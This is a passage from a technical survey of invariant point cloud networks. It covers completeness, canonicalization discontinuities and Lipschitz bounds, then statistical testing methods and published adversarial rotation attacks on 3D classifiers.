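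Message passing on distances goes further than such grouping by updating a value for each point over several rounds. All points start with the same value. In each round, every point computes a new value from the current value and distance of every other point. After the last round, the network pools the values. SchNet, a network for predicting molecular properties, works this way. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, constructed pairs of different clouds that no such network can distinguish, regardless of the number of rounds or the range of its messages.

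One pair of point clouds in this family has only six points each and can be checked by hand. Both clouds contain a = (3, 0, 1), c = (1, 1, 0), −a and −c. The first cloud adds b = (0, 2, 1) and −b, and the second adds b = (0, 2, −1) and −b.

| Squared distance | First cloud | Second cloud |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 13 | 17 |
| a to −b | 17 | 13 |
| a to c | 6 | 6 |
| a to −c | 18 | 18 |
| b to c | 3 | 3 |
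| b to −c | 11 | 11 |
| a to −a, b to −b, c to −c | 40, 20, 8 | 40, 20, 8 |

The only difference is a swap in the first two rows. In both clouds, a and −a have the same list of distances, so they have the same value after one round, as do b and −b, and c and −c. In the next round, a again receives one message from distance √13 and one from √17. Both messages carry the value shared by b and −b, so they don't reveal which point sent which. The new values therefore also agree between the clouds, as they do in every later round. Limiting the range of messages doesn't help, because it removes the same distances from both clouds. But the shapes differ, because only the first cloud contains a triangle with squared side lengths 3, 6 and 13.

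Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti extended the family to clouds of any size by adding more pairs of points, and the family includes chemically plausible molecules. Networks that use angles can distinguish the two clouds in every pair in this family, because each angle involves three points.

A representation merges many more shapes when the message range is short, because local distances and angles do not determine how separate patches are oriented relative to each other. If an object has two well-separated parts and every point's neighbours lie in its own part, an attacker can turn or move one part without changing the output.

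### Complete invariants

A complete invariant gives different values to any two clouds that are not transformed versions of each other. In *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs*, Hordan, Amir and colleagues (2024) worked out how much information a network must carry to be complete in three dimensions. They proved that two rounds of message passing on distances separate all clouds in which no two points have the same list of distances. The exceptions, which include the six-point clouds above, have measure zero, so randomly placed points form one with probability zero.

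To cover the exceptions, a network can keep a value for every pair of points instead of for every point. The centroid and two points not in line with it fix a coordinate system. A third point's inner products with those two, and the signed volume the three span, then locate it exactly. Hordan and colleagues proved that one round of updates built on this idea is complete for rotations and reordering. A variant without the sign is complete when reflections count as the same shape. They also proved completeness for a network that keeps a value for every triple of points and uses only inner products.

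A cloud of 1,024 points has about a million ordered pairs, and updating each pair from all the other points takes about a billion steps per round. Using triples instead of pairs raises this to about a trillion steps.

Other designs reach completeness less directly. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* analyses the network GeoNGNN, which marks one point, runs ordinary message passing on distances, repeats this for every point and pools the results. The mark removes the ambiguity in the six-point example. Once a is marked, the points at distances √13 and √6 from it are √3 apart in the first cloud and √11 apart in the second. The paper also proves that DimeNet, SphereNet and GemNet, three molecular networks that use angles, can be complete. These proofs require every pair of points to exchange messages. Whether the networks stay complete when messages reach only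 nearby points is an open question.

The paper also reports tests on 17 pairs of highly symmetric point clouds. SchNet and a plain distance network separated none of them, while DimeNet, GeoNGNN and two networks with vector features (PaiNN and MACE) separated all 17. Nobody has proved PaiNN or MACE complete, so they may fail to separate other pairs.

All these proofs describe what a design can do with suitable functions inside it. They assume that the functions that combine messages never give the same output for two different collections, which training doesn't guarantee. A classifier also has to merge some shapes, since different chairs must get the same label. Completeness means only that the design doesn't force two different shapes to have the same label, and the trained layers may still give them the same one.

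*On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* gives a test for the measure-zero set of clouds that a distance network might fail to identify. The test gives each point a weight that depends only on its distance from the centroid, then computes the weighted average position. If some choice of weights moves this average away from the centroid, the network can identify the cloud. In the six-point clouds, opposite points always have equal weights, so the average always stays at the centroid. Even with a generous tolerance for near-symmetry, fewer than 0.1% of the clouds in ModelNet40 and in QM9, a collection of small molecules, were ones that a distance network may fail to identify.

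Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, like Hordan and colleagues, argue that the exceptions still matter because they affect nearby point clouds. Suppose a network gives clouds X and Y the same output, and its output changes by at most L times the displacement of the points. Any cloud within δ of X and any cloud within δ of Y then have outputs at most 2Lδ apart. The network can therefore separate these neighbours only weakly unless L is large, which makes it sensitive to noise.

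An adversary gains from a merged pair only if the two shapes have different true labels. The known pairs are molecules and small abstract point clouds, and nothing in this work suggests that a typical ModelNet40 chair has the same representation as a lamp. The theory therefore gives more reason for concern about molecules, where two merged structures can have different energies, than about furniture.

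### Points that maximum pooling ignores

Maximum pooling also discards information. Networks such as PointNet compute K features for each point separately, then take the maximum of each feature over the cloud. Choosing one point that attains the maximum for each feature gives a set of at most K critical points, which alone determine the output. Deleting any other point leaves the output unchanged, as does moving it anywhere that doesn't raise one of the K maxima.

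Max pooling can give different shapes the same vector. If each point's features are x, −x, y, −y, z and −z, the pooled vector describes the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the object. A sphere of radius 1 and an axis-aligned cube with edges of length 2, both centered at the origin, give (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and so does the sphere with any number of extra points inside the box. These features are not rotation-invariant, but the same argument applies to invariant ones.

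A trained network has many more features and describes shape in much more detail. When K is as large as the number of points, the bound of K critical points allows every point to be critical, so one has to count the critical points on the trained network. If each feature depends on a point's neighbourhood, a point that isn't critical can still matter because it may lie near one that is. Using the mean alongside the maximum gives every point some influence on the features, though perhaps too little to affect the label.

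Because the network ignores most of the points, a random loss of points often leaves the critical ones in place, and then the label cannot change. But if all the critical points of a chair lie on its seat and legs, the network would still label it a chair after the backrest was deleted, even though it would then be a stool, a separate category in ModelNet40. An adversary who wants a different label also has an easier search, because only changes to critical points, or new points that exceed one of the maxima, have any effect.

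### Errors from too much invariance

The chair without its backrest is an adversarial input because it belongs to a new category but the classifier still gives it the old label. Adversarial inputs usually change the label of an object that stays in its category. This fault, called excessive invariance, arises when a classifier is invariant to a change that matters. A reflection-invariant network used to sort left shoes from right ones has the same fault.

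Certificates do not protect against this error, because all three claims are that the label stays the same, and excessive invariance makes them easier to satisfy. A certificate for displacements can even guarantee the error if its bound ε is large enough for the adversary to turn the object into a different kind of object.

Distances between objects of different categories therefore limit how large correct certificates can be. Let r be the registration distance between a chair and a stool, after the best rotation and matching of their points. Suppose a classifier labels both correctly and has certificates of size ε₁ for the chair and ε₂ for the stool. If ε₁ + ε₂ were at least r, some intermediate shape would lie within both bounds and would need both labels. The two sizes must therefore add up to less than r; if they don't, at least one label is wrong.

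Certified accuracy does not measure this fault, because it counts only the original test objects and their labels. To look for it, a tester has to deform an object until people would give it a different name, while keeping the network's features nearly constant.

### A standard pose that jumps

Canonicalization preserves the shape, but the standard pose can change abruptly. For example, suppose an equilateral triangle is centred at the origin, with its corners at distance 1 and one of them on the positive y axis. The sums of x² and of y² over the corners are both 1.5 and the sum of xy is 0, so the triangle spreads equally in all directions of its plane and has no main axis.

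Multiplying the heights by a factor s changes the sum of y² to 1.5s², so the main axis is vertical when s is greater than 1 and horizontal when s is less than 1. As s goes from 0.999 to 1.001, the corners move by only 0.0024 in total (Frobenius norm), but the main axis turns by 90 degrees and the corners' coordinates in the standard pose change by about 2.4. Choosing factors closer to 1 on either side of it shrinks the displacement but not the change in pose.

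A simple function f, the largest first coordinate among the corners, stands in for a network to show the effect. The table also includes a slight shear, which moves every corner sideways by 0.001 times its height. This makes the sum of xy slightly positive and turns the main axis to about 45 degrees.

| Triangle | Main axis | f averaged over axis signs | f averaged over signs and axis order |
|---|---|---|---|
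| Stretched (s = 1.001) | vertical | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Squeezed (s = 0.999) | horizontal | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sheared by 0.001 | diagonal | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Averaging over both orders of the axes removes the jump between stretching and squeezing, because both cases have the same two axes. It doesn't remove the jump to the sheared triangle, which has different axes. All three triangles are within a few thousandths of one another, but the average is 0.81 for the stretched and squeezed triangles and 0.84 for the sheared one.

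Real objects such as square stools, round tables and most vases have the same problem. Any shape that looks the same after a third, quarter or smaller fraction of a turn about some axis spreads equally in all directions perpendicular to that axis. When a program samples points from such an object, the random placement of the points determines the standard pose, and moving the points slightly can change it. For other shapes, the axes turn by an angle of roughly the change in the matrix S = XᵀX divided by the gap between the eigenvalues concerned. An evaluation of this type of classifier should therefore check how small those gaps are in the objects the classifier will be used on.

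Sorting the rows by first coordinate can also change the representation abruptly. If two points have first coordinates 0 and 0.001, raising the 0 to 0.002 swaps their rows, even if the points are far apart in the other coordinates. The swap doesn't affect a network that ignores order, but a network that reads the rows in sequence receives a very different input.

### Why no better rule exists

No rule for choosing the pose can avoid abrupt changes for all point clouds. Dym and colleagues proved that no continuous canonicalization exists for rotations in d dimensions when d is at least 2 and the cloud has at least d points. If reflections are included, the result holds for more than d points. In three dimensions, it therefore applies from three points for SO(3) and from four for O(3), which covers every practical cloud. They constructed continuous rules for smaller clouds.

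The proof starts with pairs of points in the plane, scaled so that the squares of their four coordinates sum to 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional sphere, and their orbits under rotation form a two-dimensional sphere. A continuous canonicalization would choose one pair from each orbit, placing a copy of the two-dimensional sphere inside the three-dimensional one. Any such copy can be shrunk continuously to a point inside the three-dimensional sphere. Mapping each pair back to its orbit would then shrink the original two-dimensional sphere to a point within its own surface, which is impossible. An induction extends the result to higher dimensions.

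No continuous rule can put two or more points in two or more dimensions into a standard order. Averaging over a set of equally weighted orders always preserves continuity only if the set contains all n! orders. In the plane, averaging over any bounded number of equally weighted rotations also fails to guarantee continuity, and Dym and colleagues conjecture the same for higher dimensions. They leave open whether a continuous rule can choose pose and order together. The rotation theorem still covers the principal-axis pose, which leaves the rows in their given order.

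The theorem concerns the pose and does not prove that any particular classifier is discontinuous. If the pose jumps, some continuous network placed after it has a discontinuous output, but another may have learned to produce an output that does not jump.

Dym and colleagues tested equiadapt, a published code library for learned canonicalization. A Vector Neuron network computes a pose, and an ordinary network then processes the rotated point cloud. They trained the whole system on ModelNet40 and chose a cloud whose points all lie in the same direction from the origin. They mixed small amounts of random clouds into it and measured the average relative difference between the results. They repeated the test with a random asymmetric cloud.

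| Where they measured the difference | Near the symmetric cloud | Near the generic cloud |
|---|---|---|
| In the canonical pose | 1.11 | 0.000017 |
| After the second network | 0.041 | 0.0009 |

The pose differed about 65,000 times as much near the symmetric cloud as near the generic one. After the second network, the factor was about 45. At the symmetric cloud itself, the program returned no valid number. This happens because the step that builds perpendicular axes from two learned vectors becomes unstable when the vectors are almost parallel.

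The system is therefore invariant by design but still unstable at some inputs, which suggests where an attacker might search. However, the final outputs differed by only 4%, which may be too little to change a label, and the experiment did not count label changes. Objects whose points lie along a single line are also unusual, so the results are weak evidence about tables and vases, for which the gap between eigenvalues is more relevant.

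### Weighted frames

Dym and colleagues restore continuity by averaging over several poses with unequal weights, a method they call a weighted frame. Each weight changes continuously with the cloud and falls to zero before its pose becomes ambiguous. In the plane, each point defines one pose, in which the cloud is rotated so that the point lies on the positive x axis. The pose is ambiguous only if the point is at the origin, so points that are close to the origin relative to the farthest point have weight zero.

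In the triangle example, each corner has a weight of almost exactly one third. In each of the three poses, one corner lies on the first axis at a distance of about 1, so the weighted average of f is 1.00 for the stretched, squeezed and sheared triangles.

A pose in three dimensions needs two points, one to fix an axis and the other a plane through it, and its weight vanishes when the two are in line with the origin. There are n(n − 1) poses, so 1,024 points require over a million runs of the network. Reordering takes fewer runs, because 3(n − 1) suitably chosen directions are enough if no two points coincide, which is 3,069 for 1,024 points. The program sorts the points along each direction and weights each order by the smallest gap between two projected points, so its weight shrinks to zero as two points approach a swap.

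A program can reduce computation by drawing a few poses or orders at random according to their weights, but its output is then random and invariant only on average. Dym and colleagues tried this for reordering, on handwritten digits converted to 100 points in the plane. A small network without invariance reached 25.5% accuracy, and one with points sorted along the x axis reached 85.6%. With a weighted frame, the network reached about 75% from a single sampled order, roughly 86% from five and over 88% from 25. The experiment did not test adversarial inputs.

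Continuity is also a weak guarantee against an attacker. It ensures that a small enough displacement has a small effect, but does not specify how small the displacement must be. Dym and colleagues leave open the question of when a frame has a bounded rate of change.

### Bounds in both directions

Let d(X, Y) be the registration distance between two clouds and f an invariant representation. Two inequalities put numbers on the failures described above:

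‖f(X) − f(Y)‖ ≤ C · d(X, Y)

c · d(X, Y) ≤ ‖f(X) − f(Y)‖

A representation is upper Lipschitz if it satisfies the upper bound for some fixed C, which means it cannot jump. The principal-axis pose does jump, so it fails this bound for every C. A representation is lower Lipschitz if it satisfies the lower bound for some fixed c > 0. Such a representation is complete, because the bound prevents it from merging different shapes. A bi-Lipschitz representation satisfies both bounds.

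Completeness alone doesn't guarantee the lower bound, because two shapes can have different features that are much too close together. In *Toward bilipshiz geometric models*, Sverdlov, Rosen and Dym (2025) proved that the lower bound fails for every network that passes messages on distances, provided its internal functions are upper Lipschitz. The result holds for three or more points in two or more dimensions and for any number of rounds. In three dimensions it also follows from the merged pairs above, but in the plane it is new because distance networks can be complete there.

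The proof compares a flat shape, the points (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a slightly bent copy in which the first point is raised by ε and the second is lowered by ε. The centroid stays at the origin. Rotating or reflecting the straight cloud leaves its middle point at the origin, which is ε away from the matching point of the bent cloud. Matching the middle point to a different point only increases this distance, so the registration distance is at least ε. The distances between points change much less, because each displacement is perpendicular to the line. For example, the distance between the first two points grows from 1 to √(1 + 4ε²), which is about 1 + 2ε².

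| ε | Registration distance, at least | Total change in the three distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00027 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000027 |

When ε shrinks by a factor of 10, the change in the distances shrinks by a factor of 100. The network's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distances, so it changes by at most Lε² for some constant L. No positive c can satisfy cε ≤ Lε² for every small ε, so the lower bound fails.

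The effect is strongest for flat objects. On a flat panel whose points are about 0.1 apart, raising one point by 0.01 increases its distance to its nearest neighbours by only about 0.0005, and to all other points by less. The output of a distance network therefore barely changes when such a panel is slightly rough or bent. This does not hold if the object also has points well above or below the panel. If the panel is a tabletop, for example, raising a point directly above a leg by 0.01 increases its distance to the foot of that leg by the full 0.01.

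This weakness does not help an adversary who wants to change the label. Such a network satisfies the upper bound, because the changes in the distances, summed over all ordered pairs of points, are at most 2n^(3/2) times the registration distance. This rules out jumps, but for 1,024 points the factor is 65,536, too large to yield useful certificates by itself. The bound applies when all pairs of points exchange messages. If each point uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, a small displacement can replace one neighbour with another on the opposite side, and the output can jump again. The missing lower bound matters where a slight bend distinguishes two categories, since an adversary could then make a real change that barely affects the network's output.

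Sverdlov and colleagues repair the lower bound by adding directions. For each reference point xᵢ in a planar cloud, their model takes the inner products of every other point with xᵢ and with xᵢ rotated by 90 degrees, and divides both by the size of the cloud. Bending the line now changes the second inner product in proportion to ε rather than ε². The model then combines the results from all reference points using bi-Lipschitz functions, such as one that projects the collected vectors onto fixed directions, sorts the projections and takes weighted sums. The proof covers all clouds in the plane.

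In three dimensions the model uses pairs of reference points and their cross product, much like the complete networks of Hordan and colleagues. It is invariant to rotations, shifts and reordering but not to reflections. The proof assumes that the cloud is not too close to a line. After centring, some pair of points must satisfy ‖xᵢ × xⱼ‖ ≥ κ‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm and κ > 0 is fixed in advance. Every cloud that is not exactly a line satisfies this for some κ, but κ may have to be tiny. If 1,024 points lie at a typical distance of 0.7 from the centre and none is farther than 1, the largest possible κ is about 0.002. The constants c and C depend on κ, and the proof shows that they exist but does not compute them.

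The model also needs over half a billion inner products for a cloud of this size, and Sverdlov and colleagues tested only the two-dimensional version. They compared it with EGNN, a common network based on distances, on matching the points of two 90-point clouds after one had been rotated, reordered and slightly perturbed. Without noise, both matched every point. At a noise level of 0.01, their model matched 88.7% and EGNN 85.5%, and at 0.1 the figures were 49.5% and 40.3%. This suggests that the lower bound helps preserve fine detail, but the experiment tested matching under random noise rather than classification under attack.

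Certifying a label requires a numerical value for the Lipschitz constant C. If no score can change by more than C times the displacement, and the top score leads the next by m, then no displacement smaller than m/(2C) can change the label. A bi-Lipschitz design rules out jumps and merged shapes in principle, but if C is unknown, it can't certify the label of any particular object.

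## Testing a trained classifier with random and worst-case rotations and reorderings

A proof of invariance applies to a classifier's design, not to the program users run, which includes trained weights, file-loading code and rounded arithmetic. Tests of that program should start with quick software checks, which catch many coding errors within minutes. Random rotations then show how often a label changes. The search for the worst rotation comes last because it takes the most computation. A network without built-in invariance will fail the software checks, so only the later tests are informative for it.

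### Software checks

The first check is to run the classifier twice on the same file. The scores should agree, except for small differences in the last digits on some parallel hardware. If they don't, something random is still active, such as a sampling step or dropout (a training technique that switches off randomly chosen features). Batch normalization left in training mode can also change the scores, because an object's scores then depend on the other objects in its batch.

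The tester then transforms the raw file before the program samples, centres or scales the points, because transforming them afterwards would leave those steps untested.

| Change to the file | Versions to run | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | 20 random orders, six sorted orders, each point moved to the first row in turn | Equal up to rounding |
| Exact rotations | The 24 rotations that carry the coordinate axes onto one another | Equal up to rounding |
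| General rotations | 20 random rotations | Equal up to rounding |
| Reflection | x becomes −x, alone and followed by random rotations | Equal if the claim is for O(3), usually different for chiral shapes if the network can tell mirror images apart |

Random orders alone are a weak test. If farthest-point sampling starts at the first row, 1,000 random orders of 1,024 points have a 38% chance of never starting at a given point, whereas moving each point to the first row in turn covers every start in 1,024 runs. If the loader keeps only the first half of the rows, a random order still gives the classifier a whole chair with fewer points, but an order sorted by height gives it half a chair. The six sorted orders in the table come from sorting by x, y or z in either direction.

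The 24 exact rotations only swap coordinates and change signs, so a computer applies them without rounding error. They can't replace general rotations, because a network that uses a fixed cubic grid could pass all 24 and still depend on orientation.

The comparison should cover scores as well as labels. Suppose a network scores an object 9.0 for chair and 3.0 for stool, and rotating the object changes these scores to 7.0 and 5.0. The label is the same, but the network is not invariant. An object with a smaller gap between its scores might well have changed label. If no score moves by more than t, the label can change only when the top two scores were within 2t of each other. The largest score change and the smallest gap between the top two scores are therefore worth recording together.

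Single-precision arithmetic rounds each result by up to about 6 parts in 100 million, and these errors build up over many layers. The tester can repeat the comparison in double precision instead of guessing a tolerance. Rounding errors then shrink by a factor of about 500 million, while differences caused by a real dependence on order or orientation stay the same size. For example, if a score difference of 0.00002 drops below 10⁻¹², rounding caused it. Isolated large jumps that appear on different objects in the two precisions suggest ties, such as two points equally far from a third.

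*Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for which this comparison would be useful. One of its modules averages the cloud's responses to a set of sampled directions. The paper presents a proof that the module is rotation-invariant, but the published formula averages over finitely many directions, and most rotations don't map a fixed finite set of directions onto itself. Exact invariance would need an average over the whole sphere. The difference may be far too small to change labels, and a double-precision test would measure it.

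The test code also needs checking, which can be done by running the rotation test on PointNet. PointNet's predictions depend on orientation, so it should fail. If it passes, the test is faulty, for instance because the code rotates a copy of the point cloud that never reaches the network.

### Drawing rotations uniformly

A statistical claim about random rotations depends on how the tester draws them. Testers usually draw them from the uniform distribution, so the object's starting orientation doesn't affect the distribution of its final orientations.

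The simplest method uses unit quaternions, which are lists of four numbers (w, x, y, z) whose squares sum to 1. A rotation by angle θ about a unit axis u corresponds to w = cos(θ/2) and (x, y, z) = sin(θ/2)u. The program draws four independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, divides them by the square root of the sum of their squares, and fills in the rotation matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
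|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 − 2(y² + z²) | 2(xy − wz) | 2(xz + wy) |
| Row 2 | 2(xy + wz) | 1 − 2(x² + z²) | 2(yz − wx) |
| Row 3 | 2(xz − wy) | 2(yz + wx) | 1 − 2(x² + y²) |

If the four numbers are equal and positive, each becomes 1/2 after the division. The matrix then rotates points by 120 degrees about the line x = y = z, taking the x axis to the y axis, y to z and z to x.

The method works because the joint density of the four normal numbers depends only on the sum of their squares, so every direction in four-dimensional space is equally likely. Applying a fixed rotation after the sampled one multiplies their quaternions, which rotates the sphere of unit quaternions and leaves the distribution unchanged. For O(3), the program also multiplies the matrix by −1 with probability one half. For rotations about the vertical axis, one uniformly random angle is enough.

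Drawing three uniform angles, one per coordinate axis (Euler angles), does not produce uniformly distributed rotations. Suppose a program turns an object about z, then y, then x, each time by a uniform angle between −180 and 180 degrees. The turn about z doesn't move the object's own vertical axis, and the turn about x doesn't change the angle between that axis and the x axis, so how close the two end up depends only on the turn about y. The object's axis ends up within 10 degrees of the x axis, at either end, when the y angle is within 10 degrees of 90 or −90, which happens 11.1% of the time. Under uniform rotations, the object's axis is equally likely to point anywhere on a sphere, and the two caps around the x axis make up only 1 − cos 10°, or 1.5%, of the surface.

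Uniform Euler angles thus produce these poses about seven times too often and others too rarely. Every set of rotations still gets at least 2/π, or 64%, of the probability it would have under uniform rotations. A tester who has already sampled Euler angles uniformly over the full range can therefore multiply the resulting bound on the rate of label changes by π/2, about 1.57, to get a valid bound for uniform rotations.

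An attacker can draw rotations from any distribution. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew angles separately for each axis. This did not weaken their attack, but it means their success rates are not the rates for uniformly random rotations.

### The protocols z/z, z/SO(3) and SO(3)/SO(3)

Papers describe rotation tests with a code such as z/SO(3). The part before the slash gives the rotations applied to the training objects, and the part after it gives those applied to the test objects. The letter z stands for random rotations about the vertical axis, and SO(3) for random rotations about any axis.

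- z/z measures accuracy on upright objects and reveals nothing about tilted ones.
- z/SO(3) tests on tilted objects a network that saw none in training. High accuracy here has to come from the design or from a pose-correcting step.
- SO(3)/SO(3) shows how accurate a network is after training on all kinds of rotations. It can't separate built-in invariance from learned tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced RIConv++, see z/SO(3) as the test that shows the strength of invariant designs, because such designs generalize to rotations absent from training. On ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned indoor objects, RIConv++ scored 80.3% under all three protocols, according to the RISurConv paper by Zhang and colleagues. An ordinary network typically does much worse under z/SO(3) than under the other two protocols, as Point Transformer v2 did on ModelNet40.

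Testing each object at one random rotation gives a fairly precise estimate of average accuracy but almost no information about any single object. For a claim of invariance, the share of objects whose predicted label changes under rotation is more informative than the accuracies with and without rotation, and it can be computed from the same runs.

### What 1,000 unchanged labels show

If a fraction p of all rotations changes an object's label, then n independent uniform rotations all leave the label unchanged with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is 5% at p = 0.3% and lower for any larger p. So if 1,000 rotations produce no label changes, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 0.3%. For other sample sizes with no changes, the bound is about 3/n, so 10,000 rotations give 0.03%. One change in 1,000 rotations raises the bound to 0.47%, and five changes raise it to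 1.05%.

These bounds hold for one object at a time. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects are correct, the tester can allow each bound only a 0.05/2,468 chance of being wrong. With 1,000 unchanged labels per object, the bound then rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%.

An adversary can still easily exploit bad rotations that make up only a small fraction of all rotations. Suppose every rotation within an angle d of some particular rotation changes the label. The rotations at angle θ from that rotation correspond to a sphere of quaternions with radius sin(θ/2), whose area is proportional to sin²(θ/2) = (1 − cos θ)/2. Normalizing gives the angle a probability density of (1 − cos θ)/π. Integrating this from 0 to d shows that the bad region fills a fraction (d − sin d)/π of rotation space, with d in radians.

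| Radius of the bad region | Share of all rotations | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples needed to hit it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.000028% | 99.97% | 10.6 million |
| 5° | 0.0035% | 97% | 85,000 |
| 10° | 0.028% | 75% | 10,600 |
| 20° | 0.22% | 11% | 1,300 |
| 30° | 0.75% | 0.05% | 400 |

The share of rotations in a small region grows with the cube of its radius, so detecting a region with half the radius requires eight times as many samples. The bound of 0.3% allows a region with a radius of 22 degrees. An adversary who knew roughly where it was could easily hold an object in it, even though 1,000 random tests had produced no failures.

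### Testing for equivalence

Many comparisons of upright and rotated accuracy find no statistically significant difference, but this is not evidence of invariance, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 objects right when they are upright and 87 when they are rotated. Rotation makes four correct classifications wrong and one wrong classification correct. The usual paired test gives a p-value of 0.375, but the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 6.6 percentage points to a gain of 0.6, so the data are compatible with a serious loss.

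An equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, say 2 percentage points, rather than zero. To pass, the network needs one test to reject a loss of 2 points or more and another to reject a gain of 2 points or more, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. The network fails on the 100 objects above. It would pass on 2,468 objects with ten losses and eight gains, because the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.2 points.

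A classifier can have equivalent accuracy before and after rotation without being invariant. If rotation made the predictions for 200 of the 2,468 objects wrong and corrected 200 others, accuracy would not change. The interval around that zero change would be about ±1.3 points, so the network would pass the equivalence test, although rotation had changed whether about one object in six was classified correctly. It is better to test the share of objects whose predicted label changes, because losses and gains cannot cancel in it and the test needs only an upper bound.

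If a network is designed to be exactly invariant, a single score difference that persists in double precision shows that the program is not exactly invariant, so the test needs no margin. Equivalence tests are for networks that learned their tolerance from rotated training data, where the practical question is how large the remaining effect is.

### Searching a grid

The simplest worst-case search tries a grid of rotations fine enough that every rotation lies within some angle δ of a grid rotation. The volume formula gives the minimum grid size. When δ is 5 degrees, each grid rotation covers 0.0035% of the space, so the grid needs at least 28,000 rotations, and more in practice because regions that leave no gaps must overlap. A δ of 10 degrees needs at least 3,600 rotations, and a δ of 1 degree needs at least about 3.5 million. For rotations about the vertical axis alone, 36 are enough when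 δ is 5 degrees.

At the speed reported for RIConv++, testing 28,000 rotations of all 2,468 test objects would take about a day and a half on one machine. Such a grid is certain to hit any region of misclassified rotations with a radius of 5 degrees, which 1,000 random rotations would usually miss. It can still miss a narrower region, because the search doesn't bound how fast the scores change between grid rotations. Searching more finely around the grid rotations where the correct label's score is closest to that of the highest-scoring wrong label would improve the test with little extra computation.

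### Thompson sampling and near-rotations

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues attacked four networks without built-in rotation invariance: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN (a graph network) and RS-CNN (a convolutional network). All four had been trained with random rotations about the vertical axis.

The first attack needs only the network's outputs. It divides the range of each of the three angles into four intervals, which makes 64 boxes, and continually updates an estimate of how often rotations from each box succeed. It chooses the next box by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. For every box, the program draws a random success rate from a distribution that matches the results so far, then tries a rotation from the box with the highest draw. Draws vary more for boxes with few trials, so those boxes still get chosen sometimes. The program keeps its estimates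 from one object to the next, so it can use what worked on earlier objects.

With one try per object, the attack changed the label of 80% to 93% of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects, depending on the network. With ten tries, the range was 96% to 98%. The attack needed little searching, because one try was enough for at least four in five objects, so the result mainly confirms that the networks failed on tilted objects in general. Narrower ranges of angles are more informative. The figures below are for PointNet, with up to 100 tries per object.

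| Largest angle per axis | Success of pure rotation | Success of rotation plus deformation | Mean deformation where there was any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.21 |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.25 |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.36 |

The second attack, which produces the deformations, starts from the rotation matrix that the first attack produced and changes all nine entries by gradient descent, using the network's weights. It minimizes a loss with two parts. One pushes the label towards the second most likely category, and the other is the deformation σ(AᵀA − I), where A is the current matrix and σ denotes the largest singular value. The deformation is the largest relative change that A makes to the squared length of any vector, and it is 0 for a pure rotation because AᵀA = I.

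The success rate of over 95% within ±2.81 degrees, which the paper's abstract cites as evidence of vulnerability to near-invisible rotations, comes from an attack that also deforms the object. Rotation alone succeeded on 5.5% of objects in the same range. Some deformations were large. A deformation value of 0.36 means that the object became up to 16% longer or 20% shorter in some direction, and the largest value in this range, 2.6, means that it nearly doubled in length in one direction. The 2.81-degree limit applies to each axis separately, so the combined rotation can reach about 4.9 degrees. The limit also applies only to the starting rotation, because the published algorithm does not constrain the matrix afterwards.

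An exactly rotation-invariant network would be immune to the first attack but not necessarily to the second. Every invertible matrix A can be written as RS, where S is symmetric and stretches the object along three perpendicular directions, and R is a rotation or a rotation combined with a reflection. The attacked cloud XAᵀ then equals (XS)Rᵀ. If R is a rotation, an invariant network gives this cloud the same label as XS, so only the stretch can change the label. This leaves the attacker six of the nine free parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested no invariant network, so their paper doesn't show how often the stretch alone would succeed.

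Most certificates for displaced points would not cover such a stretch. If a cloud has 1,024 points spread evenly in all directions at a typical distance of 0.7 from the centre, stretching it by 10% along one axis moves the points by about 1.3 in total (Frobenius norm), which is 13 times the bound of ε = 0.1.

The matrices also transferred between networks, and objects attacked on one network changed the label on another 81% to 96% of the time. Much of this is probably due to the networks' general sensitivity to rotation. On DGCNN, for example, the transferred attacks succeeded 81% to 86% of the time, while a single try of the first attack succeeded 80% of the time.

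Zhao and colleagues also tried random rotations in training as a defence. When they rotated every training object, PointNet's mean accuracy fell to 69.5%. When they rotated only 10% to 30% of the objects, accuracy stayed around 90%, but the pure-rotation attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

### Gradients on the angles

Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, wanted a gradient attack that stays a pure rotation, so they let the gradient act on the three angles instead of on the matrix entries. A small turn about the z axis moves a point (x, y, z) in the direction (−y, x, 0). The loss L, which measures how badly the network classifies the object, therefore changes at the rate

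∂L/∂φ_z = Σ (−y ∂L/∂x + x ∂L/∂y),

where the sum runs over all points, and the formulas for the other two axes are analogous. Each step of the attack computes the three rates, picks the axis with the largest one and turns the object about it by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The search starts from a random rotation.

The same formula can be used to check the software with one backward pass. If a network is rotation-invariant, turning an object cannot change the loss, so all three rates must be zero up to rounding for any object. The check can miss faults in discrete steps, such as assigning points to the cells of a fixed grid, because the gradients don't include the effects of those steps.

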